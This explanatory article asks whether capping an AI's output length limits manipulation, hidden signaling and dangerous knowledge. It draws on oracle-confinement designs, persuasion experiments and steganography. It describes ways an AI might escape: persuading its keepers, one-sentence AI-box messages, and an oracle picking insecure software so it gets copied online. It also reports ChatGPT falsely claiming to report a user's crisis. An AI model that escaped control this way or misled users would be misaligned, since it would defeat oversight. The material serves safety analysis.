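# Does Limiting the Length of an AI's Output Reduce Manipulation and Hidden Signaling?

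## What an output-length limit is meant to prevent

An output-length limit caps how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system may produce in each message, over a conversation or in total. It is one of several proposed safeguards that restrict a system's output without changing its inner workings. The strictest form allows only yes or no answers. The limit is meant to give the system less room to manipulate its readers, pass hidden signals or share dangerous knowledge.

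People propose limiting output length because an AI that can only write text still acts on the world through its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions, and assumed that its confinement was otherwise perfect. The remaining problem was that "the AI can affect the world through its answers". A capable enough oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its keepers into giving it more control.

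Their oracle was hypothetical, but a chatbot has since done real damage with text alone. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT's replies convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Steven Adler, 2025) analyzes the transcript, which runs to more than a million words. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely replied that it was doing so. Although the transcript is long, it consists of a great many separate messages, and one case cannot show whether shorter messages would have done less harm.

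An AI system's answer may also go to a program that treats it as an instruction, or to a second AI model that takes it as input. The text can then have an effect by carrying a signal, without persuading anyone.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Here, manipulation means influencing someone's beliefs or choices by means they would reject if they saw them. Persuasion is broader and includes honest argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often make a similar distinction between manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe.

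Philosophers disagree on how to define manipulation. Most accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the idea that manipulation must be hidden, because they are easy to notice and most people would still call them manipulative. The disagreement matters somewhat for length limits because the tactics need different amounts of text, since nagging works by repetition and a guilt trip can fit in a sentence.

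Most experiments avoid the problem by measuring persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. An AI model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health without disclosing that goal, while a control group read information cards instead. Participants rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers called their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because both honest arguments and manipulative cues may have contributed to a change in belief. They counted the manipulative cues separately and found that more frequent cues did not consistently go with more successful persuasion.

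Studies usually measure persuasive effect, which is the shift in average agreement relative to a control group, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale. This is an imperfect measure of manipulation because a word cap that lowers it may have removed tricks, sound arguments or both.

### Hidden messages

Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary. As Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, it conceals that there is a message at all. Encryption makes a message unreadable, but a censor can still see that it is there and block it. In the classic illustration, which G. J. Simmons published in 1984, two prisoners planning an escape can communicate only through a warden who reads every letter. The warden will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious, so each letter must look innocent while carrying part of the plan.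 In the AI version, one prisoner is the AI system, the other might be a second AI system or a human accomplice, and the warden is the first system's human overseers or a monitoring program.

The payload is the information a hidden message has to deliver, and a text's hidden capacity is the number of secret bits it can carry without looking unusual. Older methods altered a finished text, which can be changed only so much before it reads oddly. Language models removed that constraint because they can write the whole text around the message from the start. Yan and colleagues count 148 methods of hiding and 60 of detection, and they describe detectors built on large language models as recent and underexplored. Part of the appeal of a length limit is that it would shrink the channel even if the warden never learned to spot the messages.

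### Converting words into bits

Language models write in tokens, so tokens are a common unit for comparing a yes or no with a paragraph. A token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), treated every message as a selection from a set of possible messages. If the set contains M equally likely messages, choosing one conveys log₂ M bits. A yes or no is therefore 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 answers is 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Shannon left meaning out of the calculation because it was irrelevant to the engineering problem. A bit count measures how many different things a system could have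 written, not the consequences of what it did write.

Free text allows an enormous number of possible messages. A 50-word message is about 65 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token holds at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so the whole message holds at most about 1,080 bits. That vocabulary size is realistic, because one of the models in Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), *Large language models and the entropy of English*, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens.

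To reach the ceiling, every token would have to be as likely as every other, and the result would be gibberish. In real prose the earlier words narrow down the later ones. Entropy is the average number of bits of real choice in each token, given the text before it. If a model assigns the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When one token is certain, H is zero. When two are equally likely and nothing else is possible, H is 1 bit.

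In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) estimated the entropy of ordinary prose by running a language model over 925 stories posted on Reddit and recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. These probabilities gave an average entropy of about 3.7 bits (2.56 nats) per token. At that rate, fifty words hold about 240 bits, less than a quarter of the ceiling.

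Shannon had reached a similar figure decades earlier by having people guess the next letter of a text. He estimated that each letter carries about 1 bit, compared with about 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. At four characters per token, the 65 tokens in the fifty words make 260 characters, or roughly 260 bits by his estimate.

The 240-bit figure is provisional. Because a model that predicts imperfectly overstates entropy, 3.7 bits is an upper estimate for stories of this kind. Context also matters. Scheibner and colleagues found that English becomes more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, and in web pages predictability was still increasing at about 10,000 characters. Fifty words therefore probably hold more than 240 bits when nothing precedes them and fewer when they come late in a long conversation.

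| Output | Tokens | Bits at most | Bits in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | – | 1 | – |
| One of 1,024 permitted answers | – | 10 | – |
| One freely chosen token | 1 | 16.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 words | 13 | 216 | 48 |
| 50 words | 65 | 1,080 | 240 |
| 200 words | 260 | 4,320 | 960 |
| 500 words | 650 | 10,800 | 2,400 |

### Four restrictions that are easy to confuse

People who want an AI system to write less may have any of four restrictions in mind, and these limit different quantities.

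A word cap limits the length of one message but not the choice of words. Developers usually set such caps in tokens, but reasoning models also use tokens to work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI counts those hidden reasoning tokens as output, so a short visible answer may use far more tokens than it contains. A cap meant to protect a reader has to apply to the words the reader sees.

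A fixed list of answers limits the number of possible messages, however long each one is. Suppose the list holds 1,024 essays that people wrote in advance. The system's choice of essay conveys only 10 bits, fewer than one freely chosen token can carry, even if the essay is thousands of words long. People can also read all 1,024 essays beforehand and remove the bad ones. Nobody can do that for free text of fifty words, where 240 bits correspond to about 10⁷² different passages. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is restricted in this way, since it must choose from a list of permitted answers. However, one way they suggest of making the list also limits length, by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting everything shorter.

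A limit on the number of turns restricts how many exchanges a user can have with a chatbot but lets each reply be any length. Soon after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, Microsoft restricted users to five questions per session and 50 per day, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*. Microsoft defined a turn in *The new Bing* (2023) as a user's question together with the reply. It the imposed the limit because very long sessions had produced answers that were repetitive, unhelpful or off in tone, a reason that had little to do with manipulation or secrecy. Consumer products have since moved towards longer conversations. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* that in August 2026 OpenAI dropped its limit on text messages to ChatGPT from free accounts but kept limits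 on image generation and voice.

A limit on total data sent covers everything that leaves a computer system. The AI company Anthropic announced a control of this type in May 2025, when it tightened security around its model Claude Opus 4. The control is meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights take up so much space that moving them out creates unusually heavy traffic, which security systems can detect and block. A fifty-word answer is only a few hundred bytes, too little to trigger the control.

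### The argument for length limits

The case for an output-length limit as a safeguard rests on four premises.

1. **Less text persuades less.** An argument needs room for its reasons and evidence, and a manipulative one needs room to win trust or work on the reader's feelings. If so, a cap on words is also a cap on influence.
2. **Less text hides less.** Every token offers some choice, and hidden messages live in that choice. Cutting the number of tokens should cut the hidden capacity along with it.
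3. **Dangerous knowledge needs space.** Some knowledge is dual-use, serving both legitimate and harmful ends, and the premise is that the harmful uses take long and detailed instruction. Anthropic built its 2025 safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a related idea. They target the extraction of "long chains" of information that would help with such work, and do not aim to block single facts that are commonly available. That is a decision about where to put a guard. It doesn't establish that every short answer is harmless.
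4. **A limit on each message limits the sum.** Someone who can receive only fifty words at a time should end up with less than someone who can receive five thousand. This needs some bound on the number of messages as well. Under Bing's old allowance of 50 questions a day, fifty-word replies would have added up to 2,500 words, or about 12,000 bits of ordinary prose, every day. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warned that answers which are safe one at a time may be dangerous in combination.

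The first three premises concern separate harms, so a cap that did not reduce persuasion might still be worth having if it limited hidden signals. The fourth matters for all of those harms whenever the limit applies to each message separately. A limit can also reduce a harm without reducing it enough. Halving the length of an answer might halve the information it can hide and still leave ample room for a payload of a few bits, so a safeguard needs some estimate of how much text, or how many bits, a given harm requires. The following sections examine each premise, beginning with that estimate.

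## The shortest harmful message

A length limit can work only if harmful messages have a minimum size. Armstrong and O'Rourke call that minimum K, and their low-bandwidth oracle is the clearest attempt to build a safeguard on it. If people knew K, they could easily set a cap by permitting only messages shorter than K.

### Taking away the answer that frees the oracle

In this simple model, someone asks the oracle a question, and it picks one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The outputs o₁ to oₙ just end the exchange. The output e leads to the oracle's escape, though the model doesn't specify how. Only escape brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle picks e.

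Nobody knows how capable AI systems will become or how easily their keepers will give in, so Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that some message would free the oracle and that the oracle is clever enough to find it. A design that holds up under those assumptions should also hold up against a weaker system.

One of the two proposed solutions, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. The other, the low-bandwidth oracle, still has an incentive to escape, but it must choose its answer from a permitted list, L, which excludes the escape message e.

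The design uses restrictions that had already been proposed. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, include yes-or-no answers and resetting the system after each question in their summary of earlier proposals for controlling an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke add an account of the conditions under which such restrictions would work.

In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either word would free the oracle. Someone has to read a longer list to make sure it doesn't contain e. At half a minute per answer, 1,024 short answers would take one person about eight and a half hours. A list written in advance holds only the answers its writers thought of, so an oracle that can express general answers needs the other method, a cap based on an estimate of K.

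Armstrong and O'Rourke don't estimate K. In one example, they suppose people are confident in messages of up to 5 bits, which allows a choice among 32 answers. At 3.7 bits per token, that is little more than one token of ordinary prose. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, and splitting it between two oracles brings back the danger that the two answers combine to cause harm.

### Why the reward must end with each answer

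Suppose K is 20 bits and the oracle can only answer yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit, but twenty answers together can reach the limit. An oracle that optimizes for its total reward over many questions could spread a harmful message across its answers, giving up the reward on a few wrong ones in order to escape.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next output. It then has no incentive to give up reward on the first question to prepare for the twentieth.

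An episode can last a long time even when the message is short. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), which invited people to submit questions to ask an oracle, gives an example in which the oracle names one team to fund from a million possible AI safety projects. People fund that team and another picked at random, and a year later they reward the oracle if its choice did better. Naming one project in a million takes only about 20 bits, but anything that happens during the year can affect the reward. One commenter worried that if a hostile AI were about to appear and would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle would avoid naming any team that would stop that AI. Its choice could then be disastrous even if every project on the list looked harmless.

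The episodic requirement is also harder to enforce than the list. Software can block any output that isn't in L, whatever the oracle's goals are, but meeting the episodic requirement means building a system whose goals really don't extend beyond the current episode. The design therefore allows for the worst case in the oracle's intelligence and motivation to escape, but still relies on developers to control how far ahead it looks. A word cap on an ordinary chatbot doesn't guarantee that the chatbot's goals end with the current episode.

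### Answers that make themselves true

A short answer can also change the thing it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking which company's stock will perform best over the next week. L is the list of companies, and the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 100 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the runner-up earns 98/99 and naming the worst earns 0.

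Investors may act on the tip, though, and change which company gains the most. Suppose that without a tip, company A would gain 3%, B would gain 2% and C would gain 1%. If a tip adds half a percentage point, A still finishes first whichever company the oracle names, so the oracle does best by naming A. If a tip adds five points, naming C lifts it to 6%, ahead of A's 3%. Any of the three answers would then come true once given and earn full reward, so the oracle could choose among them for any other reason.

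Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. In symbols, with ∅ for a blank answer, the condition is

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best given what the oracle actually does. The condition allows an answer to affect the world as long as the best answer stays the same, so the half-point tip meets it and the five-point tip fails it.

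An oracle can cause this problem even if its only aim is accuracy. In a toy market that Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate, a company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. The only accurate forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing that forecast would raise the company's profit by 75%.

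A company's name or a single number is about as short as a useful answer gets, so a tighter length limit would add no protection here. Protection has to come from choosing which questions to ask the AI.

### Can anyone know K?

K is the length of the shortest harmful message, so an upper bound on K is much easier to prove than a lower bound. A single harmful message of forty words proves that K is at most forty. Proving that K is greater than forty would mean ruling out every message of forty words or fewer, and there are far too many to check. Showing that a cap is safe requires this second kind of proof.

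K also depends on the situation. "Yes" is harmless as an answer to whether it will rain tomorrow, but it could be deadly as an answer to whether a hospital can safely switch off its backup generator. The question supplies the detail, so a one-bit answer can decide whether people act on it. A general-purpose chatbot gets both kinds of question, so a single cap for all its conversations would have to suit the most dangerous one. In some settings K may be one bit, and a cap below that would allow no answer.

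How short a harmful message can be in practice also depends on the writer's skill. An arbitrarily intelligent oracle would find the shortest one that exists, but a real system can only use the shortest one it can find, and that length should fall as systems improve. Human ability doesn't show how far it will fall. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts. If developers set a cap by testing human writers or last year's model, it may be too high for the next model.

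A vetted list avoids much of this uncertainty. Reviewers still have to guess how readers will react, but they are judging a known set of texts, usually for a known question, and can remove anything that worries them before the oracle runs. With free text, the only safeguard is a correct estimate of K. Vetting can still miss cases like the stock tip, where each answer is harmless by itself and the damage comes from which one the oracle picks.

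### The one-sentence AI-box game

Nobody can measure K directly, so people have tried to get a rough sense of it through a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, devised the AI-box game, in which one player acts as a confined AI and the other as its gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarizes the usual rules. The players exchange text for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking the whole time. The AI wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats of physical harm.

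Yudkowsky later suggested a much harder version in a comment on forum user Tuxedage's account of the ordinary game. The gatekeeper can win at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game begins. The AI player can send one prepared sentence before the gatekeeper can type. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but he gave himself a decent chance of winning if the stakes were high enough and the gatekeeper believed they could keep a superhuman AI confined.

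In effect, the game tests whether K is less than one sentence for a reader who has promised not to listen. The sentence can be fairly long. In *AI box*, a discussion thread that grew out of the comment, one participant put the chat system's limit at 510 bytes, or about 510 characters of plain English. That is roughly 95 words and, at 3.7 bits per token, about 470 bits of ordinary prose, nearly twice as much as a fifty-word message. The gatekeeper's promise also accounts for much of the game's difficulty, and someone who opens a chatbot to ask for advice has made no such promise.

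Some participants in the thread suggested what the AI might write, and others played gatekeeper and judged the suggestions. Gatekeepers mostly answered pleas for mercy and claims to have already escaped with "AI DESTROYED". One of the more active gatekeepers reported sparing only two AIs, both of which had seemed to offer something hugely valuable in their opening message. Another participant replied to one suggestion that it had earned a second sentence.

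A message that persuades someone to keep reading can be much shorter than one that persuades them to do something harmful. A commenter on Tuxedage's post doubted that the one-sentence rule restricted the AI much, because the AI has a lot more time once the gatekeeper fails to destroy it immediately. A cap on the length of each message is similarly weak if one short message can get the user to continue the conversation or remove the cap.

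The thread is poor evidence about K. The suggestions were human guesses at what a superhuman AI would write, and nobody ran the game under Yudkowsky's rules. Several suggestions relied on the AI offering something no participant could supply, such as a theory of everything or a proof that it was friendly, so the gatekeepers were reacting to a description of the theory or proof. The gatekeepers also had nothing to lose by reading on, which makes the successes hard to interpret.

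The failures are no more informative. One participant pointed out that although someone can always think of a reason to resist a particular line, it doesn't follow that a person facing a real AI would resist everything. The post that opened the thread also warns against concluding that people would be safe if they avoided the tricks shown.

Real games have produced results, though with far more text. Tuxedage's first game as the AI lasted five hours, ran to about 14,000 words, and ended in a loss. Several games later, Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses. A human player can therefore sometimes win a long game, but this is very little evidence of what a single sentence can do. Tuxedage's advice to research the gatekeeper beforehand is more relevant. It rests on the view that no argument works on everyone. If that is right, K varies from reader to reader, and a system that knows a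 lot about its reader may need fewer words.

### Counting the choices left to the system

Another approach counts the acceptable answers the system may choose among, rather than the size of the message. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) considers an untrustworthy oracle that people ask for something they can test, such as a computer program or a machine design. S is the set of all answers that would pass the test, and D is the subset that is dangerous because those answers also serve a hidden goal of the oracle's. Fischer argues that D must be tiny compared with S, since an answer that passes the test and also achieves an ambitious second goal must be very rare.

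The proposal is to rule out almost every possible answer at random before the oracle starts. Each answer survives with probability 1/m, and the oracle has to find an acceptable one among the survivors. If there are |S| acceptable answers and |D| dangerous ones, |S|/m acceptable answers survive on average. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most |D|/m, and the chance that no acceptable answer survives is less than m/|S|. So m should be much larger than the number of dangerous answers but smaller than the number of acceptable ones.

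Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ acceptable answers, about a trillion, of which 1,024 are dangerous. If m is 2³⁰, about a billion, the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most one in a million, and about 1,024 acceptable answers remain. The restriction reduces the oracle's choice among acceptable answers from 40 bits to 10.

A hash function, which assigns each possible answer a number in an effectively random way, can define the list of surviving answers, so nobody has to write it out. People pick the function at random, permit only answers whose number is zero, and can easily check whether the oracle complied.

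By this measure, a long answer can be safer than a short one. An oracle that picks a 10,000-word design from 1,024 survivors gets 10 bits to use for its own purposes, while one that writes fifty words of free text can get about 240 bits.

The method still depends on unknown quantities. Fischer admits that it isn't clear how to choose m in practice, but expects the gap between D and S to be so wide that many values of m would work. One commenter doubted this for the most ambitious requests, because they tend to involve technology that could be used to take over the world, so a large share of the acceptable answers would be dangerous.

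Another commenter noted that the oracle can choose not to answer, which gives it one more bit of influence per question. This is a problem if people respond to silence by lowering m, because the oracle could refuse to answer until the restriction was loose enough for a dangerous answer to get through. Fischer proposes asking different oracles the same question and comparing the results, but this fails if they all adopt the same strategy.

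The sharpest objection came from a commenter, Gwern, who argued that a single bit is enough to cause harm if it determines a critical decision. In his example, an oracle draws up a plan for curing cancer and has to choose between two database programs that would work equally well. It chooses the one with a history of insecure default settings, which makes it likely that outsiders will get into the database and copy the oracle onto the open internet. People could study the plan closely and see nothing wrong.

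Another commenter replied that this gives the oracle more than one bit. With one bit, the oracle can only choose between two complete plans that happened to survive, so it can't set whichever decision it likes. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, there is a one-in-four chance that neither surviving plan does. The oracle can therefore choose a plan that uses it 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no choice.

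The reply is correct, but it helps less than it seems to. With ten surviving plans, which is only 3.3 bits, an oracle looking for a flaw found in half of all reasonable plans would fail less than once in a thousand tries. Limiting the number of survivors works better against rare harms. Choosing among n random survivors can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most n, so two survivors raise a one-in-a-million danger to at most two in a million. A flaw found in half of all reasonable plans is likely to turn up even if the oracle has no hidden goal. Fischer answered Gwern that such common flaws call for ordinary security, such as keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and running the plan on a different machine.

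## How persuasive power changes with the number of words

The first premise of the argument for length limits is that less text persuades less. Experiments that make an AI write less mostly support this, but persuasion falls much more slowly than the word count.

### An AI held to human length and speed

The most direct test is the second of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI had beaten elite debaters in the first experiment, and the researchers suspected that it won because it could write so much so quickly. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. The second experiment therefore added an AI that had to write about as much as a debater, at about the same speed.

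Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations ran for two to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

The human persuaders were 43 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had taken part in the first experiment and then spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The best could win up to £1,000. The debaters held 1,081 conversations, and the limited AI held 1,396.

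| | Unlimited AI | Limited AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds per reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Persuader's words per conversation | about 1,910 | about 350 | about 280 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Persuasive effect, in points | 13.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The length limit eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, which was 4.1 points without the limit (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7) and 0.0 points with it (−1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited one (2.8 to 5.5).

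The 4.2-point drop in persuasion is modest relative to the cut in length. Replies became 81% shorter and the number of checkable claims fell by about two thirds, but the AI lost only about 30% of its persuasive effect (20% to 40% across the interval). In a whole conversation, the limited AI wrote little more than the unlimited AI wrote in a single reply.

The AI was still very persuasive when it wrote about fifty words at a time. It moved opinions roughly twice as much as the ordinary people recruited as persuaders in the first experiment, who moved them by 4.7 points. It also tied with champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, so limiting an AI to this length would not resolve concerns about AI that persuades as well as a champion debater.

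### What the test leaves open

The researchers made the AI's replies both shorter and slower, so it is unclear how much of the 4.2-point drop came from each change. At 92 seconds per reply, participants spent around ten minutes of each conversation waiting. They may have used the time to think of objections, which the researchers suggest is harder when messages are long and instant. If so, a word cap alone would reduce the AI's persuasive effect by less than 4.2 points. But the delay could also have helped the AI by making it seem more like a person. No group in the experiment received short, instant replies, which are what an ordinary chatbot with a word cap would send.

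The limit on length was also an average. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, some running over and others under, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day to bring the overall average into line. The formula was

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 57 at the halfway point, the next request is for 45. Individual replies could still be much longer than 55 words. A cap enforced by software would have stopped those, and it might have reduced persuasion further if the longest replies did more than their share of the work.

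The experiment also tested only one word limit, fifty words, so it doesn't show how persuasive ten-word replies would be. The models followed a strategy of providing information, which earlier research had found most effective in conversations with no word limit, and they had not been trained to persuade in fifty words. A model trained under the limit would probably do better, so the 30% loss may be an overestimate for future systems.

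The participants' patience biases the results in the other direction. The limited AI needed more than six turns to deliver its 350 words, and paid participants gave it the time. The researchers acknowledge that conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't shown up in the real world at all. If a reader leaves after two turns, the unlimited AI has written nearly 600 words and the limited one 110, so a cap could reduce the AI's effect by a larger share than it did in the experiment.

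Participants rated the limited AI 7.5 points higher than the unlimited AI on how human it seemed. Long, instant replies are a clue that the writer is a machine, and the limit removed that clue, though the delay may again explain much of the difference. This side effect should worry anyone who wants to use length limits as a safeguard, because making an AI harder to recognize is a drawback even if the limit also makes it less persuasive.

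### Counting claims

According to the researchers, the AI kept so much of its effect because persuasion depends on the number of checkable claims a persuader makes, and each additional claim adds less than the one before.

An automated system counted the claims in each conversation. When results were averaged within each of 13 experimental conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was similar among the human groups alone (0.89) and the AI groups alone (0.90).

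Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same increase in effect. The limited AI made 12 claims and the unlimited AI made 37, which is about 1.6 doublings. The unlimited AI's effect was 4.2 points larger, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The first 12 claims came with an effect of 9.7 points and the next 25 added less than half as much, so a word cap mostly removes the claims that matter least.

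The cap also removes a smaller share of the claims than of the words, because a model that has to be brief makes more claims per word. The limited AI made about 3.4 claims per 100 words, compared with 1.9 for the unlimited AI. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found the same pattern with a milder restriction. A version of the AI asked to keep its responses "as short as possible while still being persuasive" wrote 52% fewer words per conversation than the standard version (588 versus 1,226) but made only about a third fewer claims (17.7 versus 26.2).

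### True and false claims

Whether the claims were true mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

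This doesn't mean that lies persuade better than facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports earlier experiments with the same lead researcher, found no sign across all conditions that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. In one condition, a model explicitly told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to provide information. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

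But false claims tended to accompany persuasive ones. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o in those experiments made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. This may be because a model asked for more facts runs out of good ones. If so, a length limit might improve accuracy a little by reducing how many facts the model has to supply. But the limit doesn't filter out false claims, and a reader who gets 12 claims instead of 37 may lose useful information along with the errors.

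### Does the number of claims cause the persuasion?

The R² of 0.89 is high, but it comes from 13 averages, and no experiment changed the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Limiting the AI changed the number of claims it made, its word count and its speed at the same time.

An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues gives better evidence than the correlation. They randomly assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the reader's moral values, and a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Across all the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Because the assignment was random, the strategies caused the differences in persuasion. But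 they could have done so through something other than the number of claims, such as tone or the quality of the arguments.

The participants' ratings in the later experiment also fit the explanation that longer responses persuade more because they contain more claims. Limiting the AI's output lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

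The tie between the limited AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. Coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation, about 1.6 (54%) more than without coaching. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, it should have won by about 3.6 points. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or something about the limited AI, perhaps its slowness, held it back. When the researchers included the limited AI in their own analysis, humans came out 1.4 points ahead of AI at an equal number of claims. This fits either explanation, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

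Even if claims do cause persuasion, it matters how they do it. The researchers list three possibilities that their data can't separate:

- Each claim might add a little persuasion of its own. A cap on words would then work as intended, with diminishing returns.
- More claims might raise the chance that one of them hits on what a particular reader cares about. An AI that knew the reader well enough could send only that claim, and a cap would hardly affect it.
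- Readers might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A short list of bare assertions might then do nearly as well as a long explanation.

The second possibility would undermine length limits the most, but current systems don't seem good at finding the one claim that would persuade a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding the original opinion. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64).

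The claims account describes changes in opinion and may not apply to changes in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found no correlation between how much they changed attitudes and how much they changed behavior. In a second study, conversations that taught people more changed their attitudes more (r = 0.85) but did not make them more likely to act (r = −0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. If a length limit works by cutting facts, it may do little against an AI trying to get people to act, though nobody has tested this with a word cap.

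### One message against a conversation

Another way to restrict an AI is to let it send only one message. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested this by having some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message while others had a conversation with the same model. Conversations in these experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a single message from it, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. The single message therefore kept 71% of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and 66% with GPT-4.5. The limited AI in the later experiment kept a similar share, but it wrote more words and could answer objections. The two results come from different models and comparisons, so the match may be a coincidence.

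Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single message. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, either in a single message or over a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and a generic single message did about as well as a direct argument over six turns. The least persuasive approach was a conversation modeled on motivational interviewing, a counseling technique, in which the AI asked questions and introduced no new arguments.

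This result may conflict less with that of Hackenburg and colleagues than they suggest when they say the two contrast sharply. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. If a single message moves people by 3 points and conversation adds 41%, the difference is only 1.2 points, which their experiments would probably have missed. A 52% advantage would be just under 1.6 points, close to that threshold. They could have detected the absolute gaps of 3 or 4 points found in Britain, but the effects there were much larger overall.

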